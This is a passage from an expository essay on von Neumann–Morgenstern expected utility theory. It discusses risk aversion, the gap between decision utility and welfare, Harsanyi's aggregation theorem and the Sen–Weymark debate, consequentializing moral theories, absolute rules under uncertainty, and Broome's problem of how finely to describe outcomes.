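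The resolute chooser has a reason to keep the million, because doing so gets her what she most wanted at the start, and she would not have got it if she were the kind of person who swaps. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to make the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it once she prefers something else. McClennen's defenders judge the whole course of action, while Gustafsson judges each choice by what is still available, and neither view follows from the four axioms.

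### What it costs to comply

Gustafsson holds that the coffee drinker's preferences are irrational even if no waiter ever turns up with a suitable series of offers. He doesn't claim that avoiding pumps is useful. Bales is interested in predicting how advanced AI systems will behave, so it matters to him how much they would lose by being exploited. One premise of the argument he examines is that developers will work hard to make these systems competent and will therefore remove anything that makes them exploitable. He suspects, but doesn't argue, that the pump for completeness succeeds in this setting. He rejects the overall argument partly because there is no pump for continuity.

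A developer could also prevent exploitation without making the agent satisfy the axioms. An agent that never trades can't lose by trading, even if its preferences are circular, but it also misses every good trade. Thornley's rule is less restrictive, because it rules out only options worse than something the agent has declined. But the agent has to remember what it declined, whereas an expected utility maximizer can ignore the past.

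Maximizing has difficulties too, since nobody can form a preference in advance about every pair of lotteries. Gustafsson replies that people don't have to, just as a calculator doesn't have to store the answer to every sum. People need only a method that would give them a preference between any two lotteries they compared.

But an easy way to compare two options may not be enough to find the best of many. Someone who can buy or leave each of 40 items has about 1.1 trillion possible baskets. She can decide on each item separately if its value doesn't depend on the others. If the items affect each other's value, as left and right shoes do, she may have to compare an enormous number of baskets.

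In 2022, the economist Modibo Camara showed that if someone's choices satisfy the expected utility axioms and she can compute them in a reasonable time, she must choose as if she had split her decision into smaller ones and made each separately. The result relies on standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly. Choosing like this suits people whose goals divide in the same way, but Camara showed that others may do better, by their own standards, with shortcuts that make their choices look irrational to an observer.

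## What the utility number measures, and why it is not welfare

A woman with $1,000 in savings can stake all of it on a 20 per cent chance of having $10,000. The bet would leave her with $2,000 on average, but she would probably end up with nothing, so she keeps her money. Her choice is consistent with the axioms even though it does not maximize expected money. The axioms require only that some utility function fits her choices among gambles, and that function need not rise in proportion to money.

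### Caution about money

One function that fits her preferences is the square root of the amount she ends up with. It gives $1,000 a utility of 31.6 and $10,000 a utility of 100. The bet has an expected utility of 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is less than 31.6, so she refuses it. Economists call this risk aversion, a preference for a sure sum over a gamble that pays as much or more on average.

The same function determines her other choices. She would take the bet if the chance of winning were above 31.6 per cent. If a ticket for the 20 per cent chance were all she owned, she would sell it for anything over $400, because the ticket's expected utility is 20, which is the square root of 400.

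People with other utility functions also satisfy the axioms. Someone whose utility is linear in money takes the bet. A gambler whose utility is the square of the amount would take it even if the chance of winning were only 2 per cent, which would make the average payout $200. The axioms give no reason to prefer any of these three functions, so an economist who models a firm as maximizing expected profit has added an assumption about what its owners want.

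*VNM expected utility theory* points out that utility also belongs to whole outcomes, not to the things in them. On the woman's scale, $5,000 has a utility of 70.7, but two lots of $5,000 together have a utility of 100, not 141.4. Adding up the separate utilities of the items in an outcome therefore doesn't generally give the utility of the outcome.

### Generosity

Outcomes can include what happens to other people. Suppose the woman has $10,000 to spend on either a new kitchen or an operation for a stranger. An egoist might give the kitchen a utility of 1 and the operation 0, and an altruist might do the reverse. Both can consistently rank every gamble between these outcomes, and the theorem applies equally to both people.

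If the altruist prefers paying for the stranger's operation to buying the kitchen, then paying for the operation has the higher VNM utility, because the number only represents her preference. She may sacrifice her own comfort or happiness for the stranger, but she does not sacrifice VNM utility. If she had the same preference but bought the kitchen in a weak moment, she would have chosen the option with the lower VNM utility, but nobody would call that a sacrifice.

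For the same reason, the theorem doesn't support the old claim that everyone is selfish because everyone maximizes their own utility. A person's "own" utility represents that person's preferences, regardless of who benefits when those preferences are satisfied.

### Choosing the longer pain

The eighteenth-century utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham defined utility in terms of pleasure and pain. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) calls this "experienced utility" and distinguishes it from "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. VNM utility is a kind of decision utility.

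They illustrate the difference with a patient who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Every morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him, even though one of them hurts him. One could reply that he lacks information, and that his choices would match his experience if he knew about the shock.

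That reply is less convincing for an experiment in which people had already felt both options. Thirty-two participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in the same water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenter gradually warmed the water to 15°C without telling them. Believing that a third trial would follow, they chose which of the two to repeat. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet 69 per cent chose it, including 17 of the 21 people whose pain had clearly eased towards the end.

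Kahneman and colleagues explain this by how people remember pain. Participants judged an episode roughly by the average of its worst moment and its end, and gave little weight to its length. The same pattern appeared in a hospital study of 682 colonoscopy patients. Doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half of the patients, which was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before. Those patients rated the whole procedure better afterwards.

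Someone who consistently prefers the longer trial violates none of the four axioms, and that trial has the higher utility under the theorem. Perhaps few people would keep this preference if they thought about it, since participants who compared descriptions of a long and a short trial almost always chose the short one. The episodes were also brief, and people simply underwent them. But the results show that people's choices can fail to match their experience even when they are choosing only for their own comfort, where we would most expect the two to agree.

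Kahneman and colleagues also propose a way to measure experience without using choices. A person reports how good or bad each moment feels, and three axioms govern how the moments combine into the total utility of an episode. Adding a neutral stretch of time does not change the total, improving a moment never lowers it, and replacing one stretch with a better one always raises it, whatever comes before or after. These axioms imply that each level of feeling has a value and that total utility is the sum of these values over time. Unlike VNM utility, this scale has a natural zero, where an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

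Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems in the theory of experienced utility because it treats stretches of time as contributing separately and ignores their order. Someone might well think that a week which starts badly and ends well is better than the same moments in reverse. In any case, Kahneman and colleagues don't claim that pleasure is all that matters. They offer their measure for situations where a separate value judgement has already made experience the relevant standard.

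### How much someone wants something

An option has a higher VNM utility for a person because she prefers it. In their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed several common fallacies about VNM utility, one of which is to say that she prefers the option because its utility is higher.

Another fallacy is to count someone's caution twice. The woman with square-root utility is indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $4,000 or nothing, because the gamble's expected utility is half of 63.2, or 31.6, the same as the utility of $1,000. Her utilities already reflect her caution, which is why she is indifferent even though the gamble pays $2,000 on average. Arguing that she should take the certain sum because the gamble is riskier counts that caution again.

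Luce and Raiffa also warned against reading differences in utility as strengths of preference. Going from nothing to $1,000 raises the woman's utility by 31.6, and so does going from $1,000 to $4,000. That doesn't show she would welcome the two changes equally. She may find each extra dollar less useful than the last, or she may value every dollar equally but hate taking risks, like the coffee drinker in Buchak's example who would enjoy a second cup as much as the first. Her choices among gambles, and therefore her VNM utilities, could be the same either way.

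If she does value every dollar the same, her welfare is the square of her VNM utility. The two measures then rank all certain outcomes in the same order but differ in the sizes of the steps between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it plausible to estimate such steps from gambles. This requires assuming that the risks people take for something are proportional to how much they care about it, which none of the four axioms implies.

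### Adding two people's utilities

The last fallacy on Luce and Raiffa's list is to compare the utilities of different people. Suppose Ann and Bob have to choose between X and Y.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bob, with his scale doubled | 0 | 1.2 |
| New total | 1 | 1.2 |

At first X has the higher total. The theorem fixes each person's utilities only up to the choice of zero and unit, so we may double all of Bob's numbers. Now Y has the higher total, although neither Ann nor Bob would choose differently between any two gambles. Whether X or Y has the higher total therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

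One could set everyone's scale to 0 for the worse of the two options and 1 for the better, in which case X and Y tie. *VNM expected utility theory* suggests a similar rule for groups that make many decisions together, such as how much holiday each member gets or which charity to support. Members state their utilities, and the group adjusts them to have the same average and the same spread, so that nobody can dominate by naming enormous numbers. The post describes this as sharing power rather than welfare. Equal scales give Ann and Bob an equal say even if Ann is desperate for X and Bob only slightly prefers Y, so having an equal say doesn't mean they have equally much to gain.

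People can still compare how well others are doing. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends such comparisons using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea that the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice can serve as a unit. In one group of colonoscopy patients, an observer estimated the pain every minute, and the average of the estimates for the worst moment and the end correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings. Kahneman and colleagues take results like this as evidence that people share a common scale for pain. But this evidence concerns feelings, and we could not get it from Ann's and Bob's choices among gambles.

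### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi nevertheless used the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to argue for adding people's utilities. When he wrote *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the followers of Pareto had discredited the idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable utilities, and Abram Bergson had replaced it with a function that could take any form one's values suggested. Harsanyi showed that far fewer forms are possible if the function must also rank lotteries.

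His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed group of people and has three premises.

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries from better to worse satisfies the four axioms.
2. The moral ranking of lotteries also satisfies them.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

Economists call the third premise the ex ante Pareto principle, "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows the lottery's outcome. Harsanyi himself wrote about what people prefer rather than what is better for them. The difference matters if Ann is an altruist whose preferences already take Bob's interests into account, because adding her preferences to Bob's then counts his interests twice.

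These premises imply that the moral ranking orders outcomes by a weighted sum of the individual utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains why with two people and some fruit, and the same steps work for a grandmother choosing presents for Ann and Bob. For each of them, a bicycle is best, with utility 1, and nothing is worst, with utility 0. A kite has utility 0.6 for Ann, and a book has utility 0.5 for Bob. On the moral scale, two bicycles score 1 and no presents score 0. Suppose that a bicycle for Ann alone scores 0.4 and a bicycle for Bob alone scores 0.6. How good is it to give Ann the kite and Bob the book?

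The grandmother compares two coin-flip lotteries. In one, heads brings both presents and tails brings neither. In the other, heads brings only Ann's kite and tails brings only Bob's book. Either way, Ann has an even chance of the kite and Bob has an even chance of the book, so the two lotteries are equally good for each of them. The Pareto principle implies that they are also equally good morally. Since the moral ranking satisfies the axioms, the moral utility of each lottery is the average of the moral utilities of its two results. Having no presents has a moral utility of 0, so the moral utility of both presents together must equal that of the kite alone plus that of the book alone.

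The kite is as good for Ann as a 60 per cent chance of a bicycle, and Bob gets nothing in either case. By the Pareto principle again, the kite alone scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The book alone scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 in the same way, and the two together score 0.54. In general, the moral utility of any pair of presents is

0.4 × Ann's utility + 0.6 × Bob's utility.

The step with the coin is the questionable one. If both presents depend on the same result of the toss, Ann and Bob end up equal whatever happens. If they depend on opposite results, one child always goes without. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself may prefer the first arrangement, even though neither child has a worse chance in the second. She has to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries, but she can keep it for outcomes that are certain. Others reject the second premise, some because they think a fair coin toss can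 be better than either of its results.

*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the premises also assume everyone agrees on the probabilities. If Ann and Bob each want to bet their bicycle because each is sure of winning, they agree to the bet because at least one of them is mistaken, and it is hard to see why morality should defer to that agreement.

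### Whose utility counts for how much

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The grandmother's weights of 0.4 and 0.6 satisfy every premise, and so would 0.01 and 0.99. If we rescale the utilities so that a bicycle has a utility of 0.4 for Ann and 0.6 for Bob, the moral ranking follows an unweighted sum, but Bob still counts for as much as before.

d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2008), obtain equal weights by adding a condition of anonymity, roughly that it makes no difference who has which utilities. But equal weights mean something only if a unit of Ann's utility and a unit of Bob's are the same size, which takes a comparison that their separate rankings don't provide.

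According to *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, another forum post, Harsanyi didn't think he needed a separate premise about equality. In his other main argument, an impartial observer ranks societies as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in them. If she satisfies the axioms, she ranks them by the average of everyone's utilities, which gives the same ranking as the sum when the population is fixed. The equal chances ensure that everyone counts equally, but she must still compare being Ann with a kite to being Bob with a book. The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he thought they would make the worst position as good as possible.

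### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi's sum need not be a sum of welfare. The economist John Weymark developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Suppose Ann's and Bob's welfare rises in proportion to money, at the same rate for both, but each person's VNM utility is the square root of the money they receive. A planner can give Ann $10,000 and Bob nothing, or give them $4,000 each. The equal split has the higher sum of utilities, about 126 against 100, but total welfare is higher when Ann gets the $10,000.

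| | Total money | Sum of VNM utilities |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for Ann, nothing for Bob | $10,000 | 100 |
| $4,000 each | $8,000 | 126.5 |

A planner who maximizes the sum of VNM utilities satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises and chooses the equal split. A utilitarian would choose the other option because it contains more welfare. The planner is in effect a prioritarian, giving extra weight to benefits for worse-off people. One can therefore accept the theorem and all its premises without being a utilitarian.

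Harsanyi replied that Sen was recommending utilitarian policies while refusing to call them that, and described this as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". His reply misses the point, because Sen was asking why VNM utility should be the measure of welfare.

Fleurbaey and Mongin give a more rigorous reply in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2016). They start with a utilitarian who already ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of people's welfare, and assume that her ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that anyone who satisfies those conditions ranks outcomes by a weighted version of the same sum.

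The argument depends mainly on the assumption about lotteries. In the example with money, no such extension exists. By Harsanyi's theorem, an extension would have to rank riskless outcomes by a weighted sum of square roots, and no choice of weights makes that ranking agree with total money. A utilitarian who maximizes expected total welfare would sometimes choose an option that is worse for both people by the rankings that Harsanyi's premises use. For example, she would rather give them a shared 20 per cent chance of $10,000 each than $1,000 each for certain.

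Whether that counts against Ann depends on whether it is reasonable to be cautious about one's own welfare. If a lottery is better for her exactly when it gives her more welfare on average, her VNM utility and her welfare differ only in their zero point and unit, and Sen's objection fails. If it can be better for her to accept less welfare on average in exchange for more security, the objection stands. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that a proposal by John Broome and Mathias Risse drew attention to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he didn't think the proposal was enough to rescue Harsanyi's interpretation.

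Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), argues that the dispute is about words. Suppose some people are moving cubic boxes and one asks whether a box "twice as big" needs a door twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume, and ordinary English doesn't settle which. Greaves thinks "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before the 1940s. People could tell which lives went better, but the claim that one gain in well-being was twice as large as another had no exact meaning. On her view Harsanyi was entitled to give it one, just as a physicist writing a textbook may choose which of two quantities in relativity to call "mass".

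Greaves finds few ways to measure welfare without relying on gambles. One could count the barely noticeable steps in happiness, as Edgeworth did, or hope that neuroscience finds a natural scale. One could also divide welfare into parts that contribute independently, if there are any. Kahneman and colleagues' axioms do this for moments of experience. If a minute of severe pain is as bad as two minutes of mild pain, severe pain counts twice as much per minute, and the comparison involves no gamble. The method covers only feelings and relies on the assumptions that Mitrouchev questions. But it makes Sen's objection concrete, because it defines a quantity that a follower of Bentham could have meant by "welfare" and that need not agree with VNM utility.

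Greaves could accept this and say it is one more meaning "welfare" might have had. She is right that the planner who adds square roots and the prioritarian recommend the same policies and differ only in what they call welfare. But the utilitarian who adds up money recommends different policies, and Harsanyi can answer that utilitarian only by defending his premises.

### What utilitarianism adds to the axioms

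A person's preferences can satisfy the four axioms even if she has no view about morality. Deriving utilitarianism from the axioms requires at least five further premises, each of which some VNM-rational people reject.

| Further premise | Someone who can reject it |
|---|---|
| The moral ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms. | Someone who thinks that some moral comparisons have no answer |
| A lottery that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good morally, and better if it is better for someone. | An egalitarian who cares whether people end up equal |
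| Differences in VNM utility measure differences in welfare. | A prioritarian who thinks caution about one's own welfare is reasonable |
| People's welfare is comparable and counts equally. | A father who thinks his own children's welfare matters more |
| The right act is the one that produces the most good. | Someone who thinks it wrong to break a promise even for a better result |

Without the last premise, Harsanyi's argument yields at most a ranking of outcomes and lotteries by how good they are. Someone could accept that ranking and still deny that they must always bring about the best outcome they can.

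## What counts as an outcome, and why the axioms do not imply consequentialism

A dealer is selling a car with a failing gearbox, and a buyer asks whether the gearbox is sound. If the dealer lies, he will certainly buy the car. If she tells the truth, there is a 30 per cent chance he will buy it anyway. She wants to sell the car, but she tells the truth.

If "sale" and "no sale" are the only outcomes, her preferences violate the axioms. She prefers a sale to no sale, so by independence she should prefer a certain sale to a 30 per cent chance of one. But the theorem applies to outcomes of any kind, so an outcome can include whether she lied. There are then four outcomes, and she might assign them these utilities.

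| | Sale | No sale |
|---|---|---|
| She told the truth | 1 | 0.99 |
| She lied | 0.01 | 0 |

Telling the truth has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.993, and lying has an expected utility of 0.01. She prefers to tell the truth, and her preferences satisfy all four axioms.

A dealer may believe that lying is wrong whatever its effects, and may even refuse to tell one lie that would stop two other dealers from lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, the description of an outcome can distinguish her own lies from other people's. A person can therefore be VNM-rational and reject ethical consequentialism.

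### Rewriting moral theories as rankings

"Consequentializing" a moral theory means restating it as a ranking of outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, the method treats an act's outcome as everything that would be true if the agent performed the act, including the fact that she performed it. In 1993, James Dreier described doing this by counting any feature of an act that is relevant under the theory as part of the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, for example, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

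On one theory, acts are right because they accord with God's will, and God wants people to keep the Ten Commandments. We can consequentialize this theory by ranking every outcome in which the agent keeps the commandments above every outcome in which she breaks one. The new theory forbids the same acts, but on it murder is wrong because it leads to a lower-ranked outcome rather than because God forbids it.

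Other duties are harder to restate. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Most people think he should keep his promise. But if broken promises are equally bad whoever breaks them, two are worse than one, and he should break his. Consequentializers therefore usually let the ranking of outcomes vary from person to person. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he ranks the outcome in which he keeps his promise higher, while a bystander would prefer the outcome with fewer broken promises.

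Dreier and Douglas Portmore have claimed, roughly, that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible situation. A general procedure for constructing one is to rank the outcome of every act the original theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids.

Dreier and Portmore draw different conclusions from this. Portmore wants to keep the idea he finds compelling in consequentialism, roughly that a person may always bring about the outcome she ought to prefer, without accepting that she may kill an innocent person to produce slightly more pleasure. Dreier thinks the line between consequentialist theories and others is unimportant, because any plausible theory can take either form, much as we can give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

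The method also works in reverse. One can turn utilitarianism into a version of Kant's ethics by assuming that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximizes pleasure, but nobody would conclude that utilitarians are Kantians. If a moral theory should also explain why lying is wrong, two theories can give the same verdicts and still be different theories. Dreier could reply that a disagreement hardly matters if it never affects what anyone should do. The theorem does not help settle this, because the dealer has the same utilities whether she refuses to lie out of respect for the buyer or because she ranks worlds by how many lies she tells in them.

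### Theories that fit no single ranking

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that some moral theories cannot be consequentialized. He defines consequentialism as the claim that there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds such that an act is right if and only if it leads to the best available world. The ranking may depend on anything. He shows that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions.

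- Agent neutrality: if two people face a choice between the same worlds, the same options are right for both.
- No moral dilemmas: in every choice, at least one option is right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in some choice, then y is never right when x is available.

Abe's duty to keep his own promises violates agent neutrality. Given a choice between a world in which only Abe breaks a promise and one in which only Bert does, Abe should choose the second and Bert the first. Brown takes consequentialism to mean that there is one thing everyone should maximize, so giving each person a separate ranking isn't enough. Merging the rankings doesn't produce a single thing to maximize either. Abe never has to choose between an outcome from his own point of view and an outcome from Bert's, so many merged rankings fit equally well.

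This makes it harder to call Abe a consequentialist, but it doesn't affect whether he is VNM-rational. The theorem is about one person's preferences at a time, so Abe's can satisfy the axioms whatever Bert's are.

Moral dilemmas arise in theories with several absolute prohibitions if a person can end up in a situation where every option breaks one of them. Dreier responds that such theories are implausible. In any case, someone who believes in dilemmas can satisfy the axioms. She may think that both of her options are wrong and prefer one as the lesser wrong. Her utilities will then reflect her preference, but not her belief that both options are wrong.

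Dominance fails for satisficing theories, on which an act is right if its results are good enough. In Brown's example, an option is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative.

| Option | Well-being | Choice among x, y and z | Choice among x, y and w |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | right | right |
| y | 80 | wrong | right |
| z | 120 | right | not available |
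| w | 60 | not available | wrong |

When z is available, an option needs at least 96 to be right, so x is right and y is wrong. When w replaces z, an option needs only 80, so y is right even though x is still available. No ranking of the four options gives these verdicts. If a person were willing to take exactly the options marked "right", no utility function over these outcomes would fit her choices, so this failure does matter for the axioms. She could avoid it by treating "80 when the maximum was 120" and "80 when the maximum was 100" as different outcomes, but that kind of description has its own problems.

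### Absolute rules and uncertain cases

For the dealer, every honest outcome has a utility of at least 0.99 and every dishonest one has a utility of at most 0.01, so she never knowingly lies for gain. In choices where she knows whether she would be lying, she acts as she would under an absolute rule against lying.

The difference appears when she is uncertain whether she will lie. Suppose she can take a job on commission in which she will make an honest sale unless she gives in to pressure and sells the car by lying. If she turns the job down, she stays honest and makes no sale. On her scale, she should take the job if the chance that she would lie is below about 1 per cent. If she minded lying more, the acceptable chance would be smaller, but never zero.

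Someone with an absolute rule may refuse to accept any chance of breaking it. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. A. Schroeder describes the consequentialized form of an absolute rule against lying as, roughly, each agent assigning infinite disvalue to her own lies. Dreier's recipe gives the rule priority over everything else. Either way, her preferences violate continuity, although Hausner's ranked lists of utilities can still represent them.

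In a 2006 paper, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued that uncertainty is a serious problem for absolute rules in general. They imagine a skier whose path down a mountain will set off an avalanche and kill ten people. A bystander can stop him only by shooting him, but isn't sure whether he intends to kill them or has no idea of the danger. If he intends to kill them, the bystander may shoot him in their defence. If he has no idea of the danger, he is innocent, and the absolutist believes one must never kill an innocent person.

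If the absolutist tells her not to shoot whenever there is any chance that he is innocent, she could almost never defend anyone by shooting, because there is nearly always some chance. By the same reasoning, a court with an absolute duty not to punish the innocent could hardly ever convict.

Alternatively, the absolutist could let her shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below some limit, such as 5 per cent. Jackson and Smith object that there might be two skiers on different slopes, each threatening a different group of ten. Suppose each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The rule permits each shooting considered separately, but it forbids her to shoot both, because the chance that she would kill at least one innocent person is then 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8 per cent.

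A limit of this kind also conflicts with independence. If a single skier has a 6 per cent chance of being innocent, the agent prefers not to shoot. But if she tosses a coin and shoots only on heads, the overall chance that she kills an innocent person is 3 per cent. The limit allows that, and it gives the ten people an even chance of rescue, so she prefers tossing the coin to not shooting. Independence rules this out, because if she prefers not shooting to shooting, she must also prefer it to any mixture of the two.

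The absolutist could reply that the rule forbids only knowingly killing an innocent person. The bystander would then know whether she was breaking the rule, but the rule would also let her shoot a skier who is probably innocent. This reply is more convincing for a rule against lying, since nobody lies without knowing it. The dealer can refuse to ever lie and still treat the chance that she will give in and lie next year as an ordinary risk.

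The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that conflicts like these may reveal gaps or inconsistencies in the moral theories. That seems right about the skiers, because an absolutist needs a view about risk whether or not she accepts the axioms. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentializes his own non-consequentialist theory for this reason. He restates its verdicts for cases where the facts are known, then uses decision theory to extend those verdicts to cases where the facts are unknown.

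### Maurice's holidays

Adding "she lied" to the outcome easily made sense of the dealer's preferences. John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) gives an example where adding detail is more troubling. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly when he could have gone to the mountains. His preferences run in a circle, so they violate transitivity.

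Maurice can reply that he has four outcomes in mind, not three. Staying at home instead of visiting Rome is a restful week, while staying at home instead of mountaineering is an act of cowardice. His ranking is then

home (having turned down Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (having turned down mountaineering),

and there is no circle.

But anyone can make this reply. The coffee drinker with circular preferences about sugar could claim that one lump when two were on offer is a different outcome from one lump when three were on offer. A circle requires the same option to appear in more than one comparison, which never happens if every outcome includes a list of what else was available. Transitivity then allows any pattern of choices between pairs of options. In the extreme case, where an outcome is the whole history of what an agent observes and does, any behaviour maximizes some utility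 function.

### A fair toss

The same method can defend people against the charge of violating independence. In *VNM expected utility theory*, a parent has one car to give away. She is indifferent between giving it to her son and giving it to her daughter, but would rather toss a coin than choose between them. Independence implies that a mixture of two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either, and the paper treats this case as apparently the best argument against the axiom. Peter Diamond raised a similar objection to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967, and Mark Machina published a version about a mother and her two children in 1989.

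The parent can treat a child getting the car by winning a fair toss as a different outcome from a child getting it because she picked that child. If the first outcome has a utility of 1.1 and the second has a utility of 1, whichever child gets the car, then the toss has an expected utility of 1.1, and she prefers it to picking a child without violating independence.

In Machina's story, the daughter wins the toss, and the son then argues that their mother should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to simply giving his sister the prize. The mother answers that he has had his chance. If outcomes include how the winner was chosen, her answer is consistent, since giving the prize to the daughter now means giving it to the winner of a fair toss. Machina did not think she needed this defence. He used the story to argue that someone who violates independence can reasonably let the risks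 people have already run affect her later choices.

*VNM expected utility theory* favours keeping the simpler outcomes and applying the axioms only to strong preferences. On this reading, the parent may like the toss slightly better, but not enough to accept a gamble in which each child has a 49 per cent chance of getting the car and there is a 2 per cent chance that neither does. This fits a parent who cares only a little about fairness. The parent with utilities of 1.1 and 1 would accept the gamble if losing the car has a utility of 0, because 0.98 × 1.1 = 1.078, which is more than 1.

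Regret can explain the Allais choices in the same way. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2. Someone can then consistently make both popular choices if getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed $1 million has a utility below −1.

### Which differences may count

The honest dealer is irrational if outcomes include only money, but hardly anyone is irrational if outcomes can include everything. Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

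If it is reasonable for Maurice to care about cowardice, his two ways of staying at home are different outcomes, and his preferences are transitive. If avoiding a dangerous hobby is not cowardly, the two are the same outcome, and he is irrational. The coffee drinker has a weaker case, because one lump of sugar tastes the same whatever else the waiter offered. Unless she can find another reason to care, her preferences are still circular. The parent can appeal to fairness, which most people accept as a good reason.

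With Broome's rule, the axioms do exclude some preferences, but someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable before applying the axioms. The axioms do not imply that cowardice matters or that the waiter's other offers are irrelevant. In 1993 Broome used this point against a view often associated with David Hume, that preferences can be irrational only by being inconsistent. If it is never irrational for Maurice to prefer one way of staying at home to another, he can always escape the charge of inconsistency by claiming that preference.

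One might instead let Maurice decide, and treat two outcomes as different if he has a preference between them. He would then be consistent if he minds being a coward, and inconsistent if he insists that a week at home is the same to him whatever he turned down. This avoids judging what is reasonable, but we have to rely on what he tells us, and a coffee drinker can always avoid being called inconsistent by saying that she cares about the menu.

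The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two further responses. The first is to choose the description that best balances simplicity against fit with the rest of the person's preferences. This would count against the coffee drinker if she ignored the menu in every other decision, though a person's tastes may be complicated. The second is to accept that the theory forbids nothing and use it only to identify and measure people's beliefs and desires. This keeps expected utility useful but gives up the claim that violating the axioms is irrational.

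### Gambles that nobody could offer

Maurice's ranking implies that he prefers staying at home after turning down Rome to staying at home after turning down mountaineering. Nobody could offer him this choice, because if his only options were two ways of staying at home, he would have turned down neither trip.

The parent has a similar problem with lotteries. The theorem requires preferences over all lotteries, including those that give each outcome for certain. One of her outcomes is "my daughter gets the car by winning a fair toss", but if the daughter is certain to get the car, the toss isn't fair. The proof assigns each outcome a utility by starting from the lottery that gives it for certain, and here that lottery is impossible. *VNM expected utility theory* acknowledges that the finer description makes the theorem harder to apply, because the theorem assumes that the source of the chances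 doesn't matter to the agent.

Savage's theorem has the same problem. It requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to possible states of the world, which Broome calls the rectangular field assumption. If someone likes lemonade more on hot days, the outcomes used to describe her preferences must include ones such as "drinking lemonade in hot weather". The theorem then requires her to have preferences about an impossible act, one that would lead to this outcome if the weather were cold. The more detail the outcomes include, the more impossible acts she has to rank.

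Some impossible choices are meaningful. Brown suggests that we can make some sense of asking whether it would be wrong to choose never to have existed, and Dreier argues that the problem is less important than it looks. Maurice can tell us that he finds a cowardly week at home worse than a restful one, but a utility function requires more than this ranking. He must also be indifferent between an outcome and a gamble at some exact probability. If nobody could ever offer him the gamble, it is hard to see what would make 60 per cent the right probability and 61 per cent the wrong one.

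Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, avoids impossible gambles. It concerns preferences over propositions, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I toss a coin for the car", and requires rankings only of propositions the agent considers possible. It replaces independence with the condition that if a proposition can come true in two ways, it must not be better than both or worse than both. The parent can meet this condition because "I toss a coin" can come true by the son winning a toss or by the daughter winning one, and she likes tossing a coin exactly as much as either.

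The drawback of Jeffrey's theory is less precise measurement. Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for it in the 1960s, but the preferences the theorem covers may fit two sets of probabilities that differ on which of two events is more likely. The theorem also leaves the utilities less settled than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which fixes them up to the choice of zero and unit.

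### Utilities over what would have happened otherwise

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) includes in each outcome what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Suppose a doctor can give a patient either a standard treatment or an experimental drug. She may think it is worse to kill a patient who would have survived on the standard treatment than to fail to save one who would have survived on the drug. Her utilities then depend on the results of both treatments, although she can observe only one.

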